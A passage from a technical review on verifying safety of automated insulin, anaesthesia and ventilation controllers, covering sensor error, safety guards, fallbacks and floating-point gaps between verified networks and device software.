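The model of Vettoretti and colleagues leaves out disconnections and compression. When a person lies on a sensor, the pressure can push the reading far below the true glucose, an error known as a compression low. In *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a case report on a child with a hybrid closed loop, the pump cut or stopped insulin in response to such readings. After the artefact had passed, the child's glucose often rebounded to high levels, sometimes staying there until a caregiver intervened, even though the controller may have worked exactly as designed.

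The software needs a rule for missing readings, and that rule is part of the system to be verified. If the controller keeps using the last reading while glucose falls at 2 mg/dL per minute, the error grows by 10 mg/dL with each missed reading and reaches 40 mg/dL after four. In the Sinocare study, only 77.1% of sensors lasted the full 15 days. A proof for a whole period of wear therefore has to cover what the pump does when the sensor fails permanently.

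Manufacturing faults can also cause sensor errors. On 24 November 2025 Abbott wrote to customers about certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that gave readings below the true glucose, possibly for long periods. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025) reports that about 3 million sensors were affected. The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification, dated 4 February 2026 (*Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*). By 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. The FDA explains that a falsely low reading may lead people to skip insulin or eat carbohydrate they don't need.

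The recall instructions also address people who use the sensor with a connected insulin delivery device, but the FDA does not say how many of the injuries involved one. A closed-loop pump would respond to a falsely low reading much as a person would, by giving less insulin. If a sensor reads 40 mg/dL low and the controller holds the reading at 110, the patient's actual glucose is 150, and after a meal it can go far higher without an alarm. Unless the sensor model included this fault, it would break a guarantee that sets an upper limit on glucose, though it would never break a guarantee that glucose stays above 70.

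### Oxygen saturation and depth of anaesthesia

Pulse oximeters, the fingertip sensors in the ventilator's oxygen loop, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. If the reading is 3 percentage points too high, a controller that holds it between 88% and 96% holds the patient's true saturation between 85% and 93%. An error model centred on zero would miss this bias, because a given patient's readings all err in the same direction. A proof could treat the bias as a patient parameter that can take any value in a set range. The controller would then have to aim higher for everyone, which gives some patients more oxygen than they need.

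Depth-of-anaesthesia monitors calculate their index from a stretch of recent brain signal, so the displayed value lags behind the patient's current state. If the monitor is 30 seconds behind and the patient's index is falling by 20 points a minute, the display is 10 points too high. A controller could then continue the infusion at a displayed 45 when the patient is already at 35, below the usual surgical range. To cover this delay, which adds to the drug's own delay in taking effect, a verifier has to include the states of the last half minute as extra variables.

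### Glycemic Safety Tube control

Singh and colleagues' non-neural insulin controller, published in May 2026, has a proof that includes estimation error. The controller, Glycemic Safety Tube control, works in three stages, each of which sets a target for the next:

$$X_{\text{ref}}=\kappa_1\Psi(e_G),\qquad I_{\text{ref}}=\kappa_2\Psi(e_X),\qquad u=\bar u\,\Psi(e_I).$$

Here $\Psi$ is a smooth ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is constant outside that range. The input $e_G$ is 0 when glucose is 125 mg/dL, the middle of the safe range, and 1 when it is 180 mg/dL. The inputs $e_X$ and $e_I$ measure how far the estimated remote insulin action and the estimated plasma insulin are below their targets, as fractions of the allowed gaps. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the largest targets, and $\bar u$ is the pump's maximum rate.

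The theorem of Singh and colleagues, which keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL with no time limit, requires all three inputs to start between −1 and 1 and six inequalities to hold. The inequality for the lower limit is

$$-\underline S_G\,\underline G>(p_X+\Delta_X)(\underline G+G_b).$$

$\underline S_G$ is the smallest glucose effectiveness in the patient range, and $\underline G$ is the lower limit relative to the resting level $G_b$. The term $p_X$ is the largest gap allowed between the estimated $X$ and its target, and $\Delta_X$ is the largest error in the estimate. At 70 mg/dL the target for $X$ is zero, so the true $X$ can be as large as $p_X+\Delta_X$. As the section on patient models showed, a patient who rests at 80 mg/dL and has the nominal $S_G$ recovers from 70 only if $X$ is below 0.004 per minute, so $p_X+\Delta_X$ must stay below that value.

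Another of the six inequalities limits the estimation error further. It requires $X$ to fall quickly enough when the controller lowers its target, and the estimation error enters it twice, once in the position of $X$ and once in how fast the error can change. Even with every other term set to zero, it requires $p_X>2\Delta_X$. Combined with the lower-limit condition, this gives $\Delta_X<0.0013$.

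The same inequality requires the target $X_{\text{ref}}$ to change by less than 0.0001 per minute in each minute. If a meal can add 4 mg/dL of glucose a minute, the condition for the upper limit requires $\kappa_1$ to be at least $4/180$, or 0.022. The ramp climbs from 0 to 1 between 125 and 180 mg/dL, so somewhere it must be at least as steep as its average slope. At that point glucose could change by only about 0.25 mg/dL a minute, and it usually climbs several times faster than that after a meal. The conditions therefore look very hard to meet for ordinary meals. Singh and colleagues give no values for the gains, the allowed gaps or the error bounds, so readers cannot check from the paper whether the controller in the simulations met the conditions.

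### Are three standard deviations a bound?

Singh and colleagues write that the error bounds should enter the design as "hard guarantees rather than probabilistic assumptions". They take the bounds from an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the next state with a model and then corrects the prediction using the new CGM reading. The size of the correction depends on the estimated uncertainty of the prediction and the reading. The filter also computes a standard deviation for its own error, and each bound is three standard deviations.

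If the errors were normally distributed and the filter's model correct, an estimate would be off by more than three standard deviations 0.27% of the time. At 288 readings a day, that is about three readings every four days for each estimated quantity. A theorem that guarantees safety for all time requires the bound to hold at every reading.

The model is not correct either, because the filter uses population-average parameters for every patient. Singh and colleagues include patients whose $P_3$ is 30% above average in their simulations. For such a patient, with plasma insulin 10 mU/L above the resting level, the filter's model gives $X=0.0052$ per minute, while the patient's actual value is 0.0068. The gap of 0.0016 already exceeds the 0.0013 that the theorem can allow. The CGM readings would correct part of the gap, but the filter's computed standard deviation doesn't account for the mismatch,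 so it can't widen to cover it.

Unannounced meals add an error in the dangerous direction, because they leave the true $X$ higher than the estimate the controller uses. The filter's prediction has no meal term, so when glucose rises after a meal, the filter attributes some of the rise to weaker insulin action and lowers its estimate of $X$.

The theorem leaves out error in the glucose reading. Singh and colleagues define a bound for this error, but it appears in none of the six inequalities, and the first stage of the controller uses the true glucose. This matters little for low glucose, because the first stage calls for no extra insulin until glucose passes 125 mg/dL. At a true glucose of 70, a sensor would have to read 55 mg/dL too high to trigger any. The omission matters more for the upper limit. If a sensor reads 160 when glucose is 180, $e_G$ is 0.64 instead of 1, and the controller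 calls for less than the full insulin action that the proof relies on. A falsely low sensor like those in the Abbott recall would have this effect.

The theorem still holds if the estimates stay within the stated errors. To ensure that they do, an estimator would have to compute every state compatible with the readings, the parameter ranges and the largest meal. Its bounds would be guaranteed, but probably wider than 0.0013.

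### Computing the worst possible error

A different approach is to leave the controller unchanged and compute which starting states are safe under the worst possible sensor error at every instant. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) do this with a function $V(x,t)$ in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the unsafe region, negative inside it. $V(x,t)$ is the smallest value of $l$ that the loop can reach from $x$ between time $t$ and the horizon, under the worst errors and disturbances. If $V(x,t)$ is positive, $x$ is safe over that period.

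The calculation starts at the horizon, where $V=l$, and goes backwards in small steps $\Delta t$:

$$V(x,t-\Delta t)\approx\min\Big\{\,l(x),\ V(x,t)+\Delta t\,\min_{d,e}\,\nabla V(x,t)\cdot f\big(x,\pi(x+e),d\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller, which receives the state plus an error $e$ of limited size, $d$ is the disturbance, and $f$ gives the rate of change of the true state. The gradient $\nabla V$ points towards greater safety, so the inner minimum occurs at the error and disturbance that push the state hardest towards danger. For an insulin pump near 70 mg/dL, the worst error would normally be the one that gives the highest reading within the limit, because it leads to the most insulin.

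The inner minimum is hard to compute exactly when the controller is a neural network. Lin and colleagues use $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN to bound the network's commands over all possible readings at each state, then take the worst command in that range. This can only make more states look unsafe. The method stores $V$ on a grid of states and never passes a set from one step to the next, so it avoids the wrapping effect. A strict proof would also need a bound on the grid's numerical error.

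None of the tests is medical. In one, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a short formula uses those estimates to steer. Lin and colleagues collected the network's errors on test images and tested how large a share of them the error bound could cover before the proof failed. The aircraft was provably safe with a bound that covered 99.68% of the errors, and unsafe with one that covered 99.7%. They then searched over the two constants in the steering formula and found settings that were safe at 99.7%.

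The other test is a rover that avoids obstacles at night and loses track of its position while its headlights are off. The bound on its position error grows by 0.1 metres a second and returns to zero when the lights come on. The controller was a network trained to imitate model predictive control. Computing the command bounds took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving for $V$ took about 20 seconds. The method found a larger unsafe region for the network than for the controller it imitated, partly because of imitation errors and partly because the command bounds were loose. For the original controller, the method found many unsafe states that 10,000 random simulations from each state had missed.

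Lin and colleagues used $V$ to calculate how long the rover could drive in the dark from each state, and built a rule that turns the lights on just in time. A similar calculation, which nobody appears to have done, could show how long an insulin pump may keep dosing after its sensor drops out, given the current glucose and active insulin.

Lin and colleagues compared the two tools on a simpler rover problem. The unsafe region computed by NNV 2.0, the star-set tool, was 1.9 times as large as the other tool's at a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large at 2.5 seconds. Following NNV's documentation, they enclosed its sets in a box at every step. This discards the dependencies between variables, so a more careful setup might narrow the difference.

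The size of the grid limits what can be verified in medicine. The aircraft needed about a million grid points for three variables, and the rover needed 100 million for four. At the same resolution, the ten-variable insulin model would need $10^{20}$. The grid for the three-variable Bergman model with a sensor lag would be small enough, but only if the controller uses just the current reading, because each past reading in the network's input adds another variable.

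### Choosing the size of the error

In the aircraft test, a bound that gave a proof and one that failed differed by only 0.02% of the camera's errors. The share of errors covered was measured on the test images, and about one image in 300 fell outside the provable bound. At that rate, a glucose sensor would give nearly one reading a day outside its bound.

For glucose, an error bound that covers nearly all sensor readings is too large for any controller to handle. The older Medtronic sensor needed a bound of 40%, or 56 mg/dL at a true value of 140, to cover 98.9% of its readings. A reading of 125 with an error of up to 55 could come from a patient at 70, who must receive no extra insulin, or from one at 180 after a meal, who needs it at once, so no single dose is right for both. Lin and colleagues note that a barrier function that allows for measurement error may likewise not exist if the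 error bound is too large.

A bound of 10 mg/dL on sensor error makes proofs possible, but the median Dexcom G6's error would exceed it in about a quarter of readings. A proof that assumes this bound would be correct but would guarantee little for a person who wears that sensor.

More detailed error models can recover some of the loss. A verifier could treat the gain and offset as unknown constants for each sensor, so an error of +12 at one reading can't become −12 at the next. It could treat rare, large errors separately as faults with a weaker requirement, such as keeping glucose above 54 mg/dL instead of 70 while a fault lasts.

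The device can also check the assumption as it runs and fall back to a simpler dosing rule when a reading looks impossible. A drop of 29 mg/dL in five minutes, like the one in the 2020 predictor study, is easy to flag. A sensor that reads steadily low, like the recalled ones, is much harder to catch from its own readings. For that case, the FDA advises patients to use a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms.

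## Which failures count, and what they cost

Accepting 54 mg/dL during a sensor fault while requiring 70 at all other times is a judgement about harm. Every specification contains such judgements, which a solver can't check. As with the vancomycin theorem, a pump that never delivers any drug satisfies a ban on overdoses but would harm the patient. Paoletti, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties*, check that their virtual patient's glucose settles above 300 mg/dL without insulin, a level at which ketoacidosis becomes a danger.

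### Requirements in pairs

To close the loophole, the specification needs a second requirement that fails when the controller gives too little. The pairs below are illustrations, and a real specification would need more detail.

| Therapy | Harm from too much | Harm from too little | A pair of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | seizures, coma or death, within hours | ketoacidosis over hours to days, organ damage over years | never below 70 mg/dL, and back under 180 within three hours of a meal |
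| Propofol | low blood pressure, slow recovery | waking or moving during surgery | blood pressure down by at most 30%, and a depth index below 60 within 20 minutes |
| Ventilation | overstretched lungs, usually over hours or days | carbon dioxide build-up, or lack of oxygen within minutes | at most 6 mL/kg per breath, and at least a set volume of gas per minute |

Whether too much or too little treatment causes harm sooner depends on the therapy. Too much insulin can cause a coma the same night, while too little usually takes many hours to become dangerous. With a ventilator the order is reversed, because a paralysed patient who receives no breaths can die within minutes. Giving less when in doubt is therefore reasonable for an insulin pump but can kill a patient on a ventilator.

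Propofol lies between the two. Light anaesthesia can leave a patient aware during surgery, which is terrifying but rarely fatal. Deep anaesthesia lowers blood pressure, and even short episodes with a mean arterial pressure below 55 to 65 mmHg are associated with kidney injury, heart injury and death (Buré, Joachim and Di Meglio, 2026, *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery*).

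A controller may be unable to keep glucose both below 180 mg/dL and above 70. Suppose someone at 120 mg/dL eats an unannounced meal that raises glucose by 3 mg/dL a minute. Glucose passes 180 after 20 minutes, but insulin delivered under the skin takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach the blood. Starting at 90 mg/dL would gain only ten more minutes. To stay under 180, the controller would need extra insulin already acting before the meal, and if no meal came, that insulin could take glucose below 70. The conditions in Singh and colleagues' theorem show the same conflict. A larger meal requires stronger insulin action, which then has to fade quickly, but only the patient's body determines how fast it fades.

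*Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) cites measurements on 12 patients aged 70 to 85. Propofol had half of its maximum effect on blood pressure at a concentration of about 2 µg/mL, but needed more than 7 µg/mL for half of its maximum effect on depth of anaesthesia. Anaesthetising these patients deeply enough can therefore conflict with keeping their blood pressure up. Giving an opioid during surgery reduces the propofol a patient needs, which eases the conflict without removing it.

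Yousefi and colleagues simulated nine at-risk patients, using response models that included the effect of an opioid. They gave the safety system each patient's exact model and noise-free measurements. Even so, some patients never reached an adequate depth of anesthesia when blood pressure was allowed to fall by at most 30% or 40%. All nine did when the limit was 50%. The system uses a cautious approximation of the set of safe states, so a more accurate one might allow a few more patients to reach adequate depth under the stricter limits.

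The 50% limit is hard to defend clinically. It would allow a patient's mean arterial pressure to fall from 90 mmHg to 45, and Buré and colleagues cite recommendations to keep it above 60 to 65. Even a 30% fall would take this patient to 63. Anaesthetists resolve the conflict by giving a second drug, such as noradrenaline, to raise the pressure. But a developer whose device controls only propofol has to loosen one of the two limits.

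### How bad is 70 compared with 180?

Diabetes researchers put numbers on this question with a risk function. *Diabetes Technology* gives it as

$$f(G)=1.509\left[(\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\right],\qquad r(G)=10\,f(G)^2,$$

where $G$ is glucose in mg/dL. The score $r$ is zero at 112.5 mg/dL and rises to 100 at 20 and at 600. It works out at about 7.7 for both 70 and 180, so the two ends of the usual target range count as equally risky.

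Developers often build a different penalty into the controller. Paoletti and colleagues use MPC that penalises the squared distance from a target of about 140 mg/dL. They double the penalty below the target because low glucose has more severe consequences, a factor they chose after trying several values. The high reading that counts as equally bad as a given low reading differs between the two formulas.

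| Low glucose | Equally bad high, clinical risk score | Equally bad high, Paoletti and colleagues' penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL | 239 mg/dL |
| 54 mg/dL | 232 mg/dL | 262 mg/dL |
| 40 mg/dL | 311 mg/dL | 281 mg/dL |

The controller's penalty weights lows more heavily than the other formula does at 70 mg/dL, but less heavily at 40 mg/dL, where a person may be close to losing consciousness. Neither formula includes how long a value lasts. An hour at 232 mg/dL after dinner is routine for many people with diabetes, but an hour at 54 mg/dL is not.

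Clinicians score a whole day by averaging $r$ over the readings, counting only those below 112.5 mg/dL for the low blood glucose index. In studies that *Diabetes Technology* reviews, this index typically accounted for 40–55% of the variance in significant low-glucose episodes over the next three to six months. Because the index is an average, a day with one dangerously low hour can score the same as a day with several mildly low hours. By the formula in *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing*, an hour at 40 mg/dL counts as much as 4.7 hours at 70. *Diabetes Technology* prints the index with the score squared once more, which would raise the 4.7 hours to 22, so anyone who copies the index into a specification has to check which version they have.

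ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. For each hazard, the device manufacturer estimates both, decides which combinations are acceptable, and reduces the risks that are not. A safety proof uses neither estimate. A proof that glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL fails whether the controller allows five minutes at 69 or an hour at 35.

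A developer can account for some of the differences in severity by stating several limits of different strength, such as the weaker limit of 54 mg/dL during sensor faults, and by leaving time above 180 mg/dL to simulation. The more severe the failure, the wider the set of conditions its proof has to cover. Probability still matters because a proof's assumptions can fail. If a proof rules out glucose below 54 as long as sensor errors stay within 20 mg/dL, the remaining risk of glucose below 54 depends on how often errors exceed 20, which the manufacturer has to estimate from data.

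### When to stop the pump

A simple calculation shows how unequal costs turn into a decision. Let $p$ be the probability that glucose will go low if the pump keeps running. Let a needless suspension of insulin cost 1 and a missed low cost $r$. Keeping the pump running costs $pr$ on average. Suspending it costs $1-p$, assuming that the suspension prevents the low. Suspending is cheaper when $pr>1-p$, which gives

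$$p>\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

| A missed low costs, relative to a needless suspension | Suspend when the probability of a low exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

A requirement that glucose never goes low amounts to an infinite $r$. The threshold is then zero, so the pump has to stop whenever a low is possible. If the specification allows large sensor errors and patients who are very sensitive to insulin, a low is nearly always possible, and the only controller that meets the requirement delivers almost no insulin.

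The calculation overstates the benefit of suspension, because insulin already under the skin keeps acting. If stopping the pump prevents only a fraction $q$ of the harm, the threshold becomes $1/(1+qr)$. With $r=20$ and $q=0.5$, it rises from 0.05 to 0.09. When a low is ten minutes away, $q$ is close to zero, so suspending the pump does almost nothing and the person needs carbohydrate.

The rule also needs a trustworthy probability. Buré and colleagues tested probability forecasts on surgical records, using a conventional patient model and no neural network. From a few minutes of readings, their method predicts how a patient's blood pressure will respond to noradrenaline and forecasts the lowest reading over the next few minutes. Across 155 forecasts for 31 patients, the actual lowest reading was below the forecast's 5% level 8.4% of the time and below its 1% level 4.5% of the time. A guard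 with $r=100$ acts when the predicted probability reaches about 1%, so with forecasts like these it would often act only when the real danger was several times higher.

### Planning with quantile networks

Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan built unequal penalties for errors into their networks in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (2018). For each patient, they trained several small ReLU networks to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead from the past 180 minutes of glucose readings and insulin. One network forecasts the average. Others forecast an upper quantile, which glucose should rarely exceed, and a lower quantile, which it should rarely fall below.

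The difference lies in the training penalty. If $e$ is the actual glucose minus the forecast, the penalty for the quantile $\tau$ is

$$L_\tau(e)=\max\big(\tau e,\ (\tau-1)e\big).$$

For the 5% quantile ($\tau=0.05$), the loss penalizes a forecast that is 10 mg/dL too high 19 times as heavily as one that is 10 mg/dL too low. Training therefore lowers the forecast until only 5% of actual values lie below it. This is the same calculation as the suspension rule, since $1/(1+19)=0.05$. Dutta and colleagues print the formula with the two weights swapped relative to their definition of the error, which is probably a misprint, because it would exchange the upper and lower networks.

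At each reading, an MPC controller searches for insulin doses that bring the average forecast close to 140 mg/dL while keeping the lower network's forecast above 70 and the upper network's below 210. The search encodes the networks exactly, using constraints with binary variables, as verifiers also do. Sometimes no dose satisfies every constraint, either because the forecast is too uncertain or because the patient's recent history is unlike the training data. The controller then drops the upper network and the high-glucose limit. If there is still no solution, it drops the requirement that the average forecast stay in range. If that also fails, it stops using the forecasts and either returns to the patient's usual background insulin or stops the pump. The controller drops the low-glucose limit last, which implies that the design treats low glucose as the greater harm.

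The patient data came from 17 people, with 40 nights each, in a home trial of a pump that shuts off when it predicts a low. Dutta and colleagues report 73.2% time in range and a low in about 2% of 2,580 simulations. The simulations fall into two groups that differ a lot:

| Simulated patient | Patients | Runs per patient | Time in range | Runs with a low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second network trained on the same person's nights | 15 | 100 | 68.9% | 2.7% |
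| The Dalla Man equations | 6 | 180 | 92.95% | 2.0% |

The 73.2% doesn't match these rows, which average 76% by patient and 79% by run. The first row is also a weak test, because the controller's network and the simulated patient were trained on the same records. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the controller look better than it is, but add that a simulated patient learned from data may also introduce its own errors. A low on 2.7% of nights would mean about ten a year.

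### Why a quantile is not a bound

Unlike a reachable set, a correct 5% quantile leaves out one outcome in 20 by definition, or about 14 a day with a reading every five minutes. Most of those readings are harmless because the quantile is usually far above the limit of 70. They matter when the optimiser chooses a dose that brings the quantile down to that limit.

The networks' quantiles are also estimates, and data are scarcest in the tails of a distribution. Dutta and colleagues warn that fitting them takes a great deal of data and is sensitive to outliers. The shortage is worse at the low end, the one that matters, because their records, like those in Kushner and colleagues' linear study, leave out every night with a treated low.

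Beyond 30 minutes, the forecast understates the uncertainty for a different reason. The controller feeds its average forecasts back into the networks as if they were readings, so the lower quantile for 60 minutes ahead is calculated as if glucose will follow the average forecast for the first half hour. This ignores any forecast error in that half hour, although a real low often develops when glucose has been running below forecast for some time.

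### Guards that override the controller

A developer can also leave the controller unverified and put separate software between it and the pump. This guard checks each proposed command and replaces any that could lead to harm. The proof then covers the guard and its replacement command, so if the guard is sound, the controller can be a network of any size and can be retrained without a new proof. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes such a guard for a learned insulin controller. It scales down or rejects doses that could cause low blood glucose, using a margin calibrated on the glucose forecaster's errors. In simulation, the system cut the risk of low blood glucose by more than 60% compared with its baselines. Such calibration holds only as long as new patients resemble those who supplied the data.

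The propofol system of Yousefi and colleagues comes closer to a proof. It surrounds a PID controller, but would work the same way around a neural one. It relies on a set of states from which at least one permitted sequence of infusion rates keeps the patient within the limits. While the patient is well inside this set, the PID controller sets the infusion rate. Near the edge, the software blends the PID command with a safe one, giving the safe command more weight as the edge approaches, to avoid switching abruptly back and forth.

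Nobody knows in advance how a patient will respond. Yousefi and colleagues use nine models of how propofol lowers blood pressure and keep only the states that are safe for all of them. They prove that the safe command then protects any patient who matches one of the nine. In simulation, the pressure limit of 50% held for everyone. But the software limited everyone to the dose that suited the most sensitive patients, so most patients never reached an adequate depth of anaesthesia.

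Their remedy is to discard patient models during the operation. They call this falsification, a word that elsewhere means searching for a simulation that fails. If the measured fall in blood pressure differs from a model's prediction by more than 17 percentage points, the software drops that model and recalculates the safe states from those that remain. The first few minutes of data are enough to eliminate the outliers. All nine simulated patients then reached an index between 40 and 60, and the software was hardly more restrictive than one that knew each patient's model. If readings are missing, the software keeps all its models, so a lost signal reduces performance but not safety.

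The guarantee assumes that the patient matches one of the nine models and that measurements never differ from that model by more than 17 points. The test was built to satisfy both assumptions. Each simulated patient was one of the nine models, whereas a real patient may match none of them. The 17 points were the largest gap between measurement and model among the ten patients in the original data, so the software could not discard the right model for any of them. A new patient could have a larger gap, and the software would then discard the right model and allow more drug than is safe. Yousefi and colleagues also assume that they can predict the drug's concentration in the blood exactly, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

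In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested a guard around neural controllers that recommend insulin doses and meals. They trained the controllers on one virtual patient per age group, using eight methods that limit the expected amount of unsafe behaviour, and then tried them on nine others. Seven of the methods lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range on the new patients, and the eighth performed poorly on all patients.

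The guard takes the controller's most likely doses, uses a neural network to forecast two hours of glucose for each, and penalises any dose whose forecast goes below 80 mg/dL or too high. Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and calls for carbohydrate. For type 1 diabetes, the guard raised time in range by 3 to 8 percentage points for six of the eight methods and changed it by less than half a point for the other two.

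Kwon and colleagues prove that if the glucose forecast is too high by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most $\alpha$, a dose that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the forecast period. In the working system, however, the controller can still choose a dose that fails the check, though it is less likely to. The system also switches off the forecast check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors made it overreact, so the check is inactive just as a low begins. The theorem covers each decision separately, and the controller makes many each day. Checking several doses and keeping those with safe forecasts also favours doses whose forecasts happen to be too high, so the chosen dose's forecast may be less reliable than a typical one.

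### Is the fallback safe?

ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to check whether a protective measure creates new hazards, as guards can. Kwon and colleagues compared their guard with a simpler one that used fixed thresholds for glucose and active insulin. The simpler guard often made glucose control worse than having no guard. Its large corrections for high glucose overshot and caused lows, which triggered extra carbohydrate, and glucose swung back up.

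Stopping insulin can't make low blood sugar worse, but it can lead to ketoacidosis if it lasts too long. Pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, which Dutta and colleagues say works for up to four hours, so after four hours without delivery a person with type 1 diabetes has almost none left. Suspension therefore becomes more harmful the longer it lasts. If a missed low is 20 times as bad as a needless half hour without insulin but only twice as bad as a needless fifth hour, the probability of a low needed to justify staying suspended should rise from 0.05 to 0.33. A guard that reacts only to the current forecast won't raise its threshold this way unless the developer adds a timer or a limit on total missed insulin, and the specification should include one.

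Dutta and colleagues name two fallbacks, background insulin and complete shut-off. Background insulin is the better choice if the forecasts fail when glucose is 250 mg/dL, and shut-off is better if they fail when it is 80 mg/dL and falling. If the forecasts fail because the sensor has failed, the software may not have the glucose reading it needs to choose between them.

A ventilator cannot safely stop, so its fallback must be another way of breathing for the patient, and the proof must cover that too. In the earlier lung example, a fixed pressure gave some lungs three times the volume of others, so it would make a poor fallback. A fixed volume kept the pressure within its limit at moderate PEEP, which can be verified by hand for a patient who makes no breathing effort. The breathing rate would still have to clear enough carbon dioxide, and if a faulty flow sensor triggered the switch, the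 backup controller must not depend on that sensor.

The guard also has to switch while the patient's state is still inside an invariant of the fallback. For insulin, it therefore has to account for doses already delivered, whose remaining effect it can only estimate.

Buré and colleagues' method looks for the lowest blood pressure target at which the predicted chance of any reading below 65 mmHg is at most 5%. If no target qualifies, it falls back on the clinician to choose the dose. The method recommended a dose for 74% of 4,096 virtual patients, and 6.9% of those patients had a reading below 65. With a fixed target of 70 mmHg, 25% of patients did, but that figure includes the difficult 26% for whom the method made no recommendation, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit. Handing over to a clinician works in an operating theatre because an anaesthetist is already there. An insulin pump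 can only sound an alarm when its user is asleep, so its fallback has to stay safe until the user wakes up.

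## From the verified network to the software on the device

Every guarantee described so far, including those for guards and fallbacks, applies to a mathematical function, but the device runs a program on a chip. The chip rounds numbers, other code prepares the network's inputs and passes on its output, the processor may finish a computation late, and the developer may retrain the network. The verifier can also have bugs. Any of these can leave a device unsafe after a successful proof.

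### Rounding on the chip

Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but a chip keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, the numbers a chip can represent above $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) are at least two apart. A chip working from left to right therefore computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ as 0 in single precision and as 1 in double precision. The reordered sum $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1 in both formats.

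*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows how rounding errors can break verified claims about image classifiers without any change to the networks. Jia and Rinard dimmed a picture until the verifier could only just confirm that no permitted change to the pixels would change its classification. They then had the verifier find the permitted picture that came closest to changing the classification, and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixel values, which ranged from 0 to 1. Rounding in the network's software caused some of the resulting pictures to be classified differently, although the verifier had ruled that out.

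Errors this small matter only when a proof holds with almost no margin, so a developer can allow for them by proving a slightly stricter limit. In the vancomycin example, proving that the concentration stays below 19.9 mg/L instead of 20 mg/L leaves room for a dose error of about 6 mg. Rounding in a small dosing network should cause far smaller errors, but someone still has to bound them.

A margin doesn't help if somebody has tampered with the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added a unit to a classifier of handwritten digits. The unit computes a sum like the one above and makes the network give wrong answers when the result matches a particular precision. One such network was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and on 0.11% in 32-bit. Another responded to the order of additions, which depends on the hardware, the software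 library and the number of images processed together. On a graphics processor, it was right on 98.11% of images when it processed ten at a time and on 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

All ten verifier set-ups tested missed the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches. That order switch did not fire in any of the eight environments tried, so it shows a hole in the verifiers but not a working attack. The switches are deliberate sabotage, so these results are little evidence of how often an honestly trained network goes wrong. In the form described, the precision switch for 32-bit chips also needs weight values of about 17 million, which a developer inspecting a dosing network would probably notice.

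Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of deployed networks to require strong assumptions about the device. If the chip always adds in the same order, a verifier can produce valid bounds by using the same order, precision and rounding rule. A pump's small processor can keep a fixed order more easily than a graphics processor can. But the verifier has to match the pump's arithmetic, and Ladner and colleagues describe $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN as built for graphics processors.

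Many small chips avoid floating-point numbers and store weights as integers, a step called quantisation. This removes the dependence on order, and both studies present it as a solution, but it changes the network. Suppose a chip stores weights between −2 and 2 in 8 bits. Neighbouring values are then 0.016 apart, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.008. With a glucose reading of 400 mg/dL, that can shift a unit's input by about 3, and rounding the other weights adds more error. With 16 bits the shift is about 0.01. The developer should therefore verify the quantised network or add a bound on the rounding error to the proof.

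### Errors in the verifier

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that complete solvers, which in theory always reach the right answer, still have bugs and numerical errors that can produce false results. The paper describes verifying a mature solver directly as close to infeasible. Tools that compute reachable sets can fail too, as CORA did on the drone.

In Vancomycert, nothing would reveal such an error. When Marabou reports no counterexample, Vehicle writes the dose condition into Rocq as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Rocq never receives the network's weights. It represents the network only as some function with the stated properties, so it would accept the safety theorem even if the network lacked them. The part of Vehicle that connects specifications to training software and solvers has about 64,000 lines of code, none of which Rocq checks. Daggitt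 and colleagues think a mismatch in meaning between Vehicle and the theorem prover is unlikely because Vehicle's language is so small.

A small detail of translation can change what a proof covers. Marabou does not support strict inequalities, which made the split near the concentration limit necessary. Without the split, Marabou would search for a sum of "20 or more", so a patient already at exactly 20 mg/L would count as a violation even with no dose, and no network could pass. Sirman and colleagues call this relaxed search unsound, but it can only produce extra counterexamples, so it is too strict rather than unsafe.

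The same limitation changed "the dose is never negative" to "the dose is always above zero", so the network is exported with a small positive offset and always recommends at least a trace of drug. Unless the pump's software also treats doses below $\varepsilon$ as zero, a patient at the limit would receive a little more at every dosing time. If $\varepsilon$ were 1 mg, each such dose would add less than 0.02 mg/L, which is harmless but enough to make the theorem false for the device.

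### Certificates that another program can check

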